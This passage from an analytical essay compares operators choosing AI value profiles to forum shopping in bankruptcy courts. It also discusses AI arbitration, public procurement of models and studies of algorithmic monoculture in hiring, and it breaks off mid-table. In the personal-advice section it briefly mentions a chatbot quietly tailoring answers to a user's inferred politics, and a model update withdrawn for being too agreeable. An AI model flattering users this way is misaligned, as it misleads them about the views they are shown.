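Bankruptcy courts have competed for large cases too. *Courting Failure* (LoPucki, 2005) reports that by the end of 2001, courts in New York, Chicago, Houston and Dallas had copied Delaware's practices and publicly joined the competition. *Who rules big-case bankruptcy?* (LoPucki, 2021) reports that twenty years later, Jones in Houston was scheduling hearings for cases that companies had not yet filed, and approving some restructuring plans within a day of filing. One department store chain, Belk, completed its bankruptcy in one day. Creditors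 have little time to organise an objection when a plan moves that quickly.

A court that resists shopping may lose its cases. New York received 33% of large public company bankruptcies in 2012, the year one of its judges sent Patriot Coal to St. Louis, but only 4% in 2019 and 5% in 2020. LoPucki thinks the transfer may have caused the decline, though New York also faced new rivals in those years.

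A much older competition over company charters followed a similar course. New Jersey loosened its corporation law in the 1890s, and by 1900 an estimated 95% of major US corporations had charters there. When it tightened the law in 1913, companies turned to Delaware, which had copied the looser law. New Jersey had repealed most of the new restrictions by 1917, but in 1918 it issued 1,272 charters, while Delaware issued 2,460.

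Many judges reject this account of their motives. Casey and Macey (2021), in *Bankruptcy Shopping*, report that the National Conference of Bankruptcy Judges said all its members rule only on the facts and the law. Drain called the idea that judges slant rulings to attract cases "an offensive fantasy". The filing data can't show what any judge intended, but they are stronger evidence about lawyers, who evidently believed that some judges would treat their clients better.

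### The defence of forum shopping

Defenders argue that companies look for judges who can handle large bankruptcies, and that everyone benefits when they find one. The best recent evidence for this view is Antill and Bellon (2026), *The Real Effects of Bankruptcy Forum Shopping*, which studies roughly 16,000 Chapter 11 cases of companies based in Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey, the states bordering Delaware. Healthier companies might be more likely to file in Delaware, so Antill and Bellon compared companies by their distance from the Delaware court rather than by where they filed. Companies near the court were more likely to file there, but before bankruptcy their employment had been growing at a similar rate to that of companies further away.

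Filing in Delaware made liquidation much less likely and kept more workplaces open. There was also some evidence that unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets, were more likely to recover something. The judges seem to explain the improvement, because the advantage of filing in Delaware disappeared when Antill and Bellon accounted for whether a company had a judge whose cases tended to end like Delaware's.

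These judges may be better partly because they have more experience. *The Value of Time-Tested Bankruptcy Judges*, from Smith School of Business, summarises a study of 1,310 large bankruptcies from 1980 to 2012. The study found that cases before more experienced judges finished almost a month sooner than average, which saved about $2 million in legal fees per case. New judges took up to four years to become as efficient.

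Predictability is another attraction. Bloomberg Government's *Texas' Success in Luring Companies Now Extends to Bankruptcies* quotes Kaplan, the judge who kept the Multi-Color case in New Jersey, as writing that lawyers stake their reputations on recommending a court and so need to be able to predict what it will do. A creditor might answer that a judge who reliably favours debtors is also predictable.

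Variety among courts can also lead to useful experiments. New York created a commercial division with expert judges and streamlined procedures, partly to attract contract disputes. Klerman and Reilly see this as healthy competition, because businesses usually agree on a court when they sign the contract. At that point neither side knows who will sue, so both want a court that is fair and efficient. A plaintiff or a bankrupt company choosing alone doesn't have this reason to want a fair court.

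LoPucki replies that if companies wanted experienced judges, they would not have left Delaware. Delaware's share of large public company bankruptcies fell from 69% in 2013 to 23% in 2020, while the shares of Houston, Richmond and White Plains grew. By then Delaware had nine judges, all seemingly eligible for large cases, so a company filing there could no longer choose its judge. In a comment on Credit Slips, Levitin notes that companies were passing over experienced judges in Manhattan and Delaware for courts in Texas that had handled few large cases before 2016.

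More recent figures weaken this reply. The law firm Akerman cites a report that Delaware received 40% of business bankruptcies with more than $100 million in assets between July 2024 and June 2025, against 24% for the Southern District of Texas. These figures include private companies as well as public ones, so they aren't directly comparable with LoPucki's. Still, Delaware was again the most popular court, even though it didn't offer a choice of judge. Jones left the Houston court in 2023, and The Texas Lawbook reported that lawyers were asking whether companies had come for the court's rules or for him. The Southern District of Texas remained second after he left, so he can't have been the only attraction.

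The evidence supports a narrower defence of letting companies choose than supporters usually make. Companies near Delaware seem to have done better by filing there, but they didn't need to pick their own judge to benefit. Companies whose choice of court depended on distance may also differ from the very large ones that rent an office to reach one judge. And the studies measure survival, speed and cost, which reveal little about whether a plan treated the weaker creditors fairly. If experienced judges are better, a court system could send them more of the difficult cases by rule. It would need enough of these judges that companies couldn't predict which one they would get. Houston's panel was also meant to provide expertise, but it had only two judges, which made judge shopping easy.

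### What carries over to AI

An operator choosing an AI profile to judge applicants is much like a company choosing its bankruptcy judge. The operator chooses alone, and the applicants are bound by the result. The fairness objection therefore applies here too, whether or not the chosen profile decides any case badly.

Judging from the courts, AI vendors would probably also have an incentive to change their profiles, because they want customers. If operators preferred strict profiles, a vendor that offered a stricter one could draw customers from the rest, and a vendor that refused to follow might lose business, as New York lost bankruptcy cases.

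The defence that parties choose judges for their experience is much weaker for AI. A company that wants a skilled judge has to accept that judge's leanings too. But a designer can build all the AI profiles on the same model, so that they have similar knowledge and speed and differ mainly in their priorities. Anyone choosing among them would then gain little except a more favourable set of values.

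Persona shopping could also be harder to detect. Levitin and LoPucki could count cases because US courts publish the judge's name and the company's petition. An operator that tries several profiles and keeps the strictest may leave no public record of the choice.

Judges' workloads limit judge shopping to some extent. Levitin expects a system that sends all large cases to one or two judges to collapse once it attracts more cases than they can handle. In 2001, Delaware had too few judges for its bankruptcy cases, which made its lead in attracting them vulnerable. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite research finding that judges in crowded districts hurry through their cases and that higher courts reverse them more often.

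A limit of this kind would make a large difference in the five-profile example. Suppose each profile could handle at most 30% of cases, every applicant wanted the most lenient profile available, and places didn't depend on scores. The three most lenient profiles would fill up, and the fourth would take the remaining 10%. The agency would approve 58% of applications, with an effective number of 3.6 profiles. Under unlimited choice, it would approve 70%, with an effective number of 1. But an agency can run as many copies of a profile as it can pay for, so no queue needs to form.

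## The case for letting operators and users choose the values of their AI

Much of what people ask of AI is advice that they can ignore, such as help thinking through an election or a religious question. Choosing an adviser for these questions is unlike a litigant choosing a judge, which imposes the choice on an opponent. If a designer assigned advisers at random to keep a planned mix of values in use, a devout user might get a secular adviser and a socialist might get a libertarian one.

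Supporters of choice see an assigned mix of AI values as an imposition. On their view, a society is pluralistic when people can live by different values, so each person or institution should be able to pick the values of the AI it uses. An assigned mix might represent the population on average, but it would give many people an AI with values they never chose. Supporters apply this argument to personal advice, the choice between AI companies, arbitration and government purchasing. The argument is more convincing in some of these areas than in others, mainly because the person who chooses isn't always the one who lives with the decision.

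### Personal advice

*Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, makes the case for choice in political advice. In its example, a user asks a chatbot whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, reads a balanced summary, and then asks what they personally should think. The chatbot could refuse to say, although users dislike refusals. It could infer the user's politics from past conversations and quietly tailor its answer. Or it could offer a menu of labelled political perspectives.

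The author prefers to let users choose a perspective from a menu, because a chatbot that guesses what they want to hear tends to drift towards agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too agreeable, and soon withdrew it. Users who choose from a menu know what slant they are getting. The author, who discloses consulting income from Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto, links this to an American tradition in which citizens hear rival claims and judge for themselves. US federal guidance also leaves room for a menu, since developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

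The author built a web app to try out the idea. The app gives a neutral answer first, and the user can then ask for another from a persona with declared politics. Every persona runs on the same Gemini model with different instructions. The author also sketched three ways of offering the choice in a commercial chatbot.

| Design | How the choice works | Possible problems |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | After an ordinary answer, the chatbot offers one from a political persona | Few users may accept |
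| Side-by-side answers | The user sees several perspectives at once | More to read, and someone must decide which perspectives to show |
| Persona marketplace | The user picks a perspective before asking about politics | Cumbersome, and users may forget their choice or end up in an echo chamber |

Users can choose only from the personas they are offered. One reader asked where the app's five perspectives came from and suggested adding others, such as Green and social democratic. The author proposes that companies could write personas together with political groups, or let anyone publish one. In an open marketplace, someone would still have to decide which personas to show first.

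Suppose 1,000 people choose among five political commentators, who get 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 users. The effective number of profiles is then about 4.4. Nobody planned these proportions, but every user has the commentator they wanted, and nobody's choice has taken anything away from anyone else. Moving users to make the shares equal would raise the effective number to five but leave some of those users worse off.

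Even a lopsided result might not wrong anybody. Research by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and the essay's author found that Democrats and Republicans each preferred answers that leaned their own way to answers that leaned the other way, but both groups liked neutral answers best. If 70% of users chose a neutral commentator and the rest split evenly among four others, the effective number of profiles would be about 2. This would disappoint a designer who wanted five equally popular profiles, but the users would have little reason to complain.

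Other people have some stake in the choice, because users vote and argue based on what they hear. The essay cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. That is a good reason to show users opposing views. But partisan newspapers raise the same worry, and hardly anyone would respond by assigning newspapers at random.

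### Choosing between companies

People can also choose an AI's values by choosing the company that makes it. If companies publish the values they try to train into their models, customers can compare those values and leave a company whose values they dislike. They can also tell whether the company intended a behaviour that annoys them. Supporters add that companies with different published values would test several approaches at once, and that their models would be less likely to all fail in the same way. Users could then adjust each model within limits that no customer can remove, such as a ban on helping to build biological weapons.

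This argument depends on customers having alternatives and knowing how they differ. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and fewer still publish a stand-alone document of values. These documents only partly show how a model will decide. Anthropic's relies heavily on the model's own judgement, so a reader can learn that Claude should almost never lie, but not how it would weigh a late form against a strong medical claim. A model's decisions also depend on its training data and methods, which are largely secret.

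Customers who want to know how a model decides therefore have to test it. Most people looking for a chatbot won't do this systematically, but a bank with 10,000 old loan files can run them through every model on the market. Operators will probably learn much more about how the models differ than loan applicants do.

### A lender that chooses for its borrowers

A lender that picks the AI profile to screen its borrowers can also appeal to autonomy, because it is risking its own money. Suppose it earns $1,000 on each loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on each default. If the chance of repayment is *p*, its expected profit is

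$$1000p - 5000(1-p)$$

This is positive only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Suppose a woman with an 80% chance of repaying wants a loan for a car so that she can take a job. On average, the loan would make her $3,000 better off and cost the lender $200. An AI whose profile counted only the lender's profit would refuse her, while one whose profile also gave weight to her need might approve. The lender would choose the first profile, and the borrower would have no say in that choice even though she has much more at stake.

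The lender isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, since few people think lenders have a duty to make loans they expect to lose money on. But the lender's choice doesn't give the borrower any freedom. A user who picks a political commentator is choosing the values behind advice they will receive themselves, whereas the lender is choosing the values that will decide someone else's application.

Supporters could reply that the borrower can go to another lender, which helps if lenders differ. For example, a lender that recovered more money after defaults, and so lost only $4,000 on each, would break even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying. But these lenders differ in their costs rather than their values. Lenders with the same costs and the same interest in profit would all choose the stricter profile and refuse the woman.

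### Agreeing on an AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The decision affects both sides, and in principle both choose who makes it. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, argue that US law already allows the parties to choose an AI.

Their argument rests on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, under which courts generally enforce arbitration agreements as written. The parties can agree to skip a hearing or to require the arbitrator to pick one side's proposed award. Judge Richard Posner wrote that they could choose any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". Broyde and Mei conclude that when informed adults agree to use an AI, an outsider's belief that it lacks empathy or may discriminate is not grounds for forbidding it.

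The American Arbitration Association offers a cautious version of this. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes the association's AI Arbitrator, initially designed for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The AI organises the claims and evidence and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator can revise or reject before issuing the final one. Both parties must opt in; otherwise, the case follows the association's traditional procedure.

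The AAA estimates that the system makes cases 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. Gorer warns that arbitrators may rely on the AI's drafts and merely approve them. The parties consent to the use of AI but don't choose its values. The AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards, so the system may reproduce any leanings in those awards.

An arbitration provider could also offer a choice of value profiles, but if both parties had to agree on one, the same profile might be chosen every time. Suppose a claimant and a respondent could each strike out two of the five profiles in the earlier example, which had pass marks from 30 to 70. The claimant would remove the two strictest and the respondent the two most lenient, always leaving the profile with a pass mark of 50. Both parties would have consented and neither would have an advantage, but the effective number of profiles would be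 1. A claim that scored 45 would always fail, whereas it would have a 40% chance of passing if the five profiles were assigned at random with equal probability.

### Consent in standard contracts

Many people who agree to arbitration have little choice about it, because refusing may mean doing without a credit card or a phone. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, expects AI arbitration to spread mainly through contracts that companies write for their customers and workers. A company could require it in the small print, or adopt the rules of an arbitration provider that uses AI. Horton cites a finding that 81% of Fortune 100 companies' consumer contracts contained forced arbitration clauses, and an estimate that such clauses covered 60 million non-union workers.

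These clauses also seem to discourage people from bringing claims. AT&T had as many as 165 million customers, but between 2010 and 2019 it faced fewer than 100 arbitrations a year. Customers and workers who do bring claims get worse results against the companies that arbitrate most often than against companies that appear only once. Horton acknowledges that frequent litigants may have the same advantage in court. With an AI arbitrator, though, a company could study thousands of decisions by the same system, while a customer would probably see only one.

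Broyde and Mei argue that AI would make arbitration more affordable, and calculate that it could save an individual about $4,625 in a simple consumer case. But that total includes a $500 hearing fee that they say the business pays. Horton also reports that the median fee for individuals was $0 in consumer and employment cases at two large arbitration providers. Most of the savings would therefore go to companies, though customers might still benefit from faster decisions.

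Supporters can reply that weak consent justifies regulating contracts but not banning AI arbitration. Broyde and Mei themselves say that the parties' choice of AI adds legitimacy when the clause has no terms that are one-sided or unconscionable (so unfair that a court would normally refuse to enforce them). Horton also opposes a nationwide ban, partly because AI could improve access to justice and partly because there is no clear reason to stop two equally powerful businesses from using it. England, Scotland and France already require arbitrators to be human.

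This reply is persuasive when the parties are two construction companies with lawyers, but consumers would need someone to enforce the limits. Supreme Court decisions under the Federal Arbitration Act have made it harder for judges to strike down unfair arbitration clauses. If Broyde and Mei are right that the Act covers AI arbitration, those decisions might also protect unfair AI clauses, which would make Broyde and Mei's condition for legitimate consent hard to enforce.

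Horton argues that the Act covers only arbitration by a "person", which would leave each state free to regulate AI arbitration. Broyde and Mei disagree, partly over how to interpret the rules that let courts overturn an award for an arbitrator's misconduct. They say an AI can't commit such misconduct, so using one preserves the integrity of arbitration. Horton reads the same rules as evidence that Congress was thinking of human arbitrators.

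The AAA's opt-in rule would protect consumers well if they could decide after a dispute arose and still have an affordable alternative. A company could undermine that protection by making customers opt in when they opened an account. Xiaozhi, an AI system that decides debt collection cases in China, also requires both parties' consent, according to Horton, and works under human oversight.

### Letting the public choose for public bodies

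Someone claiming a benefit or facing an immigration court usually can't go elsewhere or negotiate over the decision-maker. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) want the public to have a say when governments buy AI. Public bodies are already adopting it. California has an assistant called Poppy for state employees, and the Los Angeles Superior Court has arranged for AI to help with research and drafting. A federal executive order requires agencies to look for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in the models they select, but agencies have no standard way to evaluate these qualities.

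Frazier and Reddie propose scoring models on "public reasoning fidelity", or how closely a model's decisions and reasons match the public's. A committee with relevant expertise would write hypothetical cases and gather the facts and arguments. A panel of ordinary people, drawn by lot to mirror the relevant population, would then decide each case and explain why. The models would get the same material, and the model that matched the panel most closely would receive a significant preference in purchasing. A model that reached the panel's answer for reasons the panel rejected would lose marks. The committee would keep the cases secret until the test so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

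Each area of government would have its own test, so the police and the army might end up with different models. The panel for immigration courts would reflect the communities that appear before them. This would give the people affected far more influence than a lender gives its borrowers. Still, a panel member who resembles an applicant doesn't face that applicant's risk of deportation, and the applicant hasn't agreed to anything.

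The test could also eliminate diversity within each area. Suppose a panel splits 60:40 in favor of granting the benefit claim with the late form, as the officials did, and the committee scores models by how often they agree with a randomly chosen panel member. A model that always grants such claims would score 60%. A model that grants them 60% of the time, matching the panel's split, would score only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. The agency would buy the first model, and the view of the 40% would disappear from its decisions.

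Frazier and Reddie warn that their approach could make policy too uniform. They also expect companies to optimise for the score, perhaps at the cost of better reasoning, since the public is sometimes wrong. They accept that there is no single public view to match on polarised subjects such as abortion and immigration, so there they would test whether a model can represent the competing arguments fairly. That test would be useful for a model that briefs officials, but a model that decides claims has to grant or refuse each one. An agency could instead buy several models and divide cases among them in the panel's proportions, which would be a form of assigned diversity in which the public sets the mix.

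### How much tastes must differ

For free choice to keep several profiles in use, no single one can be too popular. Suppose a fraction *q* of choosers prefer the most popular of five profiles, and the rest divide evenly among the other four. The effective number of profiles is then

$$N = \frac{1}{q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{4}}$$

The effective number of profiles is 3.2 if half of choosers prefer the same one, and 1.2 if 90% do. It stays at 3 or above only if the favourite attracts no more than about 53% of choosers.

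Supporters would have to show that tastes vary this much among the people who make the choice. This is plausible for political commentators but less so for loan decisions.

Even if lenders chose a variety of profiles, each profile's share of cases would depend on how much business its lenders had. If lenders with 53% of the market chose the strictest profile and the others divided their cases evenly among the remaining four, the effective number of profiles would be about 3. Borrowers' views about how to treat a risky application would not directly influence that mix.

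## The dispute over whether several profiles are worth keeping

Persona shopping can leave a designer with one profile in use instead of several. This is a loss only if the other profiles were worth keeping, which is disputed. Some writers want AI developers to build many sets of values into their systems. Others think a single good standard would be fairer and easier to check. On their view, shopping might do harm by installing the wrong profile, but having only one would not be harmful in itself.

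### Four arguments for many sets of values

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* gives four arguments for building AIs on many different constitutions, the documents that set out the values a developer intends an AI to have. The arguments are that diversification reduces risk, increases political legitimacy, creates value that emerges from the mix, and avoids locking in one set of values. A benefits agency could accept some of these arguments and reject others.

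The argument about risk is that several profiles are less likely to all be flawed, just as a farmer who plants several crops is less likely to lose them all. Suppose each profile has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, such as treating people who can't use a computer as uncooperative. With one profile, there is a 10% chance that a flawed profile handles every claim. With five profiles whose flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the expected share of claims handled by a flawed profile is still 10%, and the chance that at least one profile is flawed rises from 10% to 41%.

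An agency might well accept this trade, because the sound profiles would help expose the faulty one, but it is a bad trade if one flawed AI can do irreparable damage by itself. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* finds a similar problem in a model of people who hold power after rapid progress in AI. Having more powerholders raises the chance that at least one has excellent values and can bargain with the rest, but also the chance that one wants to destroy something irreplaceable. The essay's simple models put the ideal number at roughly 10,000 to a million powerholders. It cautions that these figures depend heavily on guesses, and suggests that the best number is higher once considerations outside the models are included. The numbers don't transfer to AI profiles, but the models illustrate why adding another set of values isn't always an improvement.

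The crop argument also assumes that the flaws are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption using multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Five profiles built on one model would probably share even more mistakes. Giving them different values protects against a mistake in the values, but not against errors that come from the model itself, such as misreading medical records.

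The legitimacy argument starts from the fact that particular people write these documents. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, raises the worry that the resulting models may reflect the writers' cultural perspectives. If there is only one document, everyone who disagrees with it has to live under somebody else's values. Several documents could give more people a share of the decisions, much as proportional representation gives smaller parties some seats.

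How well the profiles cover people's views matters more than how many there are. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the default priorities of 23 types of leading model with the trade-offs that 1,649 Americans made among safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. The participants' preferences spanned all five values, and the largest group made up less than a third of participants. A menu of two profiles, one putting honesty first and the other autonomy, did 47% better than all 23 existing types on average regret, which measures how far the options fall short of what people want.

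This is good evidence for offering people a choice of assistant, but weaker evidence for assigning profiles to benefit claims, because a claimant may not get the profile that matches their own values. Their outlook would still influence some of the agency's other decisions, but that may not reassure someone whose claim is refused.

### Groups that reason better than their members

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) develop an idea related to emergent value in more detail in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from teams of AI agents with different assumptions and methods than from one extremely capable agent. A diverse team searches more widely, and one member can often make progress where another is stuck. The team is also slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can give cautious and speculative work to different members.

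Their example of settling too early is research on peptic ulcers. For decades researchers disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing it, and in the 1980s researchers found decisive evidence for it. If everyone had judged the evidence in the same way, patients might have waited much longer for a cure.

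This benefit requires the members of a group to work on the same problem and learn from each other, which assigned profiles usually don't do. If five profiles each decide a fifth of an agency's claims, no claimant benefits from the other four profiles' reasoning. The members of a research team are also trying to find the same truth, whereas two profiles can agree on every fact about a late form and still disagree about whether to forgive it.

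Profiles can produce useful evidence even without talking to each other. Suppose an agency's only profile refuses every claim with a late form. The agency will never find out whether these claimants would have passed its later checks for fraud. If some profiles grant such claims, it can find out, and may learn that the deadline was excluding honest people. This gives some support to the argument about lock-in, since a single set of values may prevent people from collecting the evidence that would make them revise it.

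In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or closely correlated systems. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think perhaps the most compelling objection to this is that a shared mistake can go uncorrected. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. An unlucky start could make everyone abandon the better option, and then nobody would collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake. When separate groups kept separate records, society as a whole identified the better option more often.

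They add that the problem shrinks if even a few people experiment, as large online platforms already do. An agency could likewise keep a strict profile and grant a small random sample of late claims to see what happens. It would get most of the same evidence without maintaining five sets of values. Neither approach can settle how much a deadline should matter.

### The case for one standard

The strongest reason to prefer a single profile is that it treats like cases alike. With five profiles, a claimant can lose because of which profile happened to receive the file. An agency may have good reasons to want its decisions to reflect a range of views, but it would have to explain to the claimant why that range justifies refusing this particular claim.

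A single standard also gives critics just one document to challenge. An article in Lawfare argues that the rule of law depends on the public being able to contest how governments and companies use their power, and that published AI constitutions might provide a way to do so. A successful challenge to a document that governs every decision helps everybody, whereas campaigners facing five documents could win an argument about one and have to start again with the next.

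Auditing several profiles takes more cases than auditing one, though this matters less for AI than for people. If about half of all applications succeed, an auditor needs roughly 390 past decisions about each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap in their approval rates. Checking five profiles separately takes five times as many decisions. But an auditor can run the same invented files through all five AI profiles in an afternoon, which nobody could do with five human judges.

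Finally, if there is only one profile, nobody can shop among profiles, and resubmitting an unchanged file achieves nothing as long as the profile decides consistently. Applicants could still tailor their files to suit it, and having a single target might make tailoring more worthwhile. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which gaming works best against a single measure, because a trick that raises one score doesn't raise the others. But they also point out that a candidate facing several employers may do better by learning to trick one of them than by genuinely improving.

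### Does one system exclude more people?

The best-known objection to monoculture is that the same people lose everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whose story the writer Cathy O'Neil has told. Behm was rejected for one job after another, then learned that all the employers used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. If the employers had used different algorithms, the others might not have repeated the first one's mistake.

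Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes this kind of exclusion more common. They test the idea on an extreme case in which every firm hires entirely by algorithm and uses the same ranking. They reason that if this case is fairly harmless, milder forms of monoculture probably are too.

They first deny that rejection by one firm implies rejection by all. If firms hire in turn, the first takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up, whom the first turned down. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, exactly ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, though monoculture changes who those ten are.

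The next worry is that all ten might belong to one group. One biased algorithm seems far more likely than 90 algorithms with the same bias. But people can also be left out under separate algorithms without ranking last on any of them. Someone every firm ranks second is left out if each firm has a different favourite. With three candidates and two firms, a shared random ranking leaves a given candidate out a third of the time (two of the six possible orders), and so do separate random rankings (12 of the 36 possible pairs).

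Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every one of them puts some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while separate ones might not. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm can't shut out a whole group, but separate ones still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to think either situation is more realistic.

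A critic could reply that separate algorithms at least give more people a chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should have slightly smaller chances. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure about Broome's second claim, but argue that monoculture could be defensible even if that claim is true. If two candidates should ideally have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one for certain is closer to the ideal than tossing a coin.

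A shared ranking also doesn't necessarily exclude the same people year after year, since a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and experience. Separate algorithms can exclude the same person more persistently than a shared one. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. The next year both firms reverse their rankings and hire C and A, so B gets no job in either year.

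### Where the argument depends on hiring

Much of this defence depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a set score, separate algorithms would get more people hired, but they object that this assumes extra jobs would simply appear. That is a fair reply about jobs, but an agency that must pay every valid claim has no fixed number of grants, and a court deciding on bail has no fixed number of releases. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because these areas have a different structure.

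In the five-profile example, all the profiles score applications identically. If the agency had to approve exactly half of them, every profile would approve the same half, and nobody would gain anything by shopping. But when the number of approvals can vary, the choice of profile decides every contested case. Hedden and Raghavan's argument is therefore strongest for jobs, university places and grants from a fixed budget, and much weaker for benefits and bail.

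They also assume that some candidates really are better than others and that each algorithm estimates this with some error. Their answer to the loss of information under monoculture is therefore to average the estimates. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms picked better people than one equally accurate shared algorithm, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, because the errors partly cancelled out. They concede that collecting all these estimates may be too expensive in practice.

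Averaging works less well for values, because there may be no true answer for the profiles to approach. A majority vote among the five profiles approves only the applications that score above 50, and approves all of them, just as the middle profile does alone. In the benefit case, three profiles would outvote two on every late form, so combining the profiles would discard the minority's view as completely as choosing a single one.

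A certain outcome can be closer to the ideal than a lottery with badly chosen chances, but a designer of assigned diversity sets the proportions of profiles deliberately. If a late claim should have a 60% chance of success, the five profiles provide it, and a profile that always grants does not. Someone who thinks every such claimant deserves the money will reject that premise, and therefore most of the case for assigned diversity.

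### What happened to real job applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a shared supplier leads to repeated rejection. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics built a model for each client from how that client's existing employees played the games, and reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. Based on these models, pymetrics advised against 42% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

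Among people who applied to four positions, 10% (about 3,600 people) got no recommendation. Among the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 20 people) got none. Bommasani and colleagues found that, for every number of applications, the share of people who got no recommendation was higher than it would be if each position rejected people at its usual rate but independently of the others. As a rough guide, if four positions rejected people independently, all four would reject 3% of applicants at a rejection rate of 42% each, and 6% at a rate of 50% each.

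Some of this might reflect weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they can't tell whether the people every model rejected would have done the jobs well. For comparison, they cite an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which presumably used a mixture of people and software to screen them. Of the invented applicants who applied four times, 28.9% heard nothing back, close to the 33.3% expected if the companies had decided independently.

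The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the shared supplier. The earlier researchers made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, which alone would make some fail repeatedly. The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster when one company screens for many employers, but how much of the clustering comes from the company's methods is still uncertain.

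The clustering had limits. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But few people apply that widely. In a simulation, people applying to related positions needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

The same records complicate the claim that a single system is easier to audit. With all positions combined, no racial group's recommendation rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's, the usual US threshold for investigating discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the rate for Black applicants fell significantly below that threshold in 10.6% of positions. A shared supplier allowed the evidence to be collected in one place, but the overall average hid these disparities.

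### Different models, similar rejections

General-purpose AI models might be more varied than one company's games. Kim and colleagues tested this by having 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

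Variety therefore helped a great deal, though much less than complete independence would have. Some of the 20% may have been clearly unsuitable for the job, in which case agreement about them was correct. The newest models tested were from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one job. The number of people without work was fixed, and applicants benefited in some ways when firms shared a single model. Those who got jobs tended to like them more, because a candidate one firm wanted would attract others too. Applying widely also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. People with the time and money to try many decision-makers gain most when those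 decision-makers disagree, which is one of the complaints against persona shopping.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied how the agreement arises. They compared each of ten open models from different developers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The models chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time.

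Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. For comparison, ten models choosing at random would exclude about 1% of applicants, and ten that always agreed would exclude about half. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models getting better at matching skills and experience to the job, which made them agree about who was the stronger candidate. Employers would welcome this, and perhaps most applicants would too.

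But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants after post-training, a shared shift that is harder to defend. Exclusion then averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. These were fairly small models choosing between short profiles, so real hiring may differ. Still, the result gives less reason to expect that using ten suppliers would give an older applicant ten independent chances.

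None of these studies deliberately gave models different values, so they can't show what five assigned profiles would do. They do suggest that diversity won't appear just because employers use several models. Anyone who wants diversity has to build it in and then check that the profiles disagree on actual cases.

### Who chose the one profile

A designer might read all this and decide to use a single profile, which would be collapse by design. Cases could also all end up with one profile because the people choosing prefer it, which is collapse by selection. The effective number of profiles is 1 either way, but the people who live with the decisions may fare very differently.

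Suppose five employers screen applicants with the profiles from the worked example. Everyone applies to all five, and any number of people can pass the screening.

| How the employers get their profiles | Pass at all five | Pass at some | Fail at all five |
|---|---|---|---|
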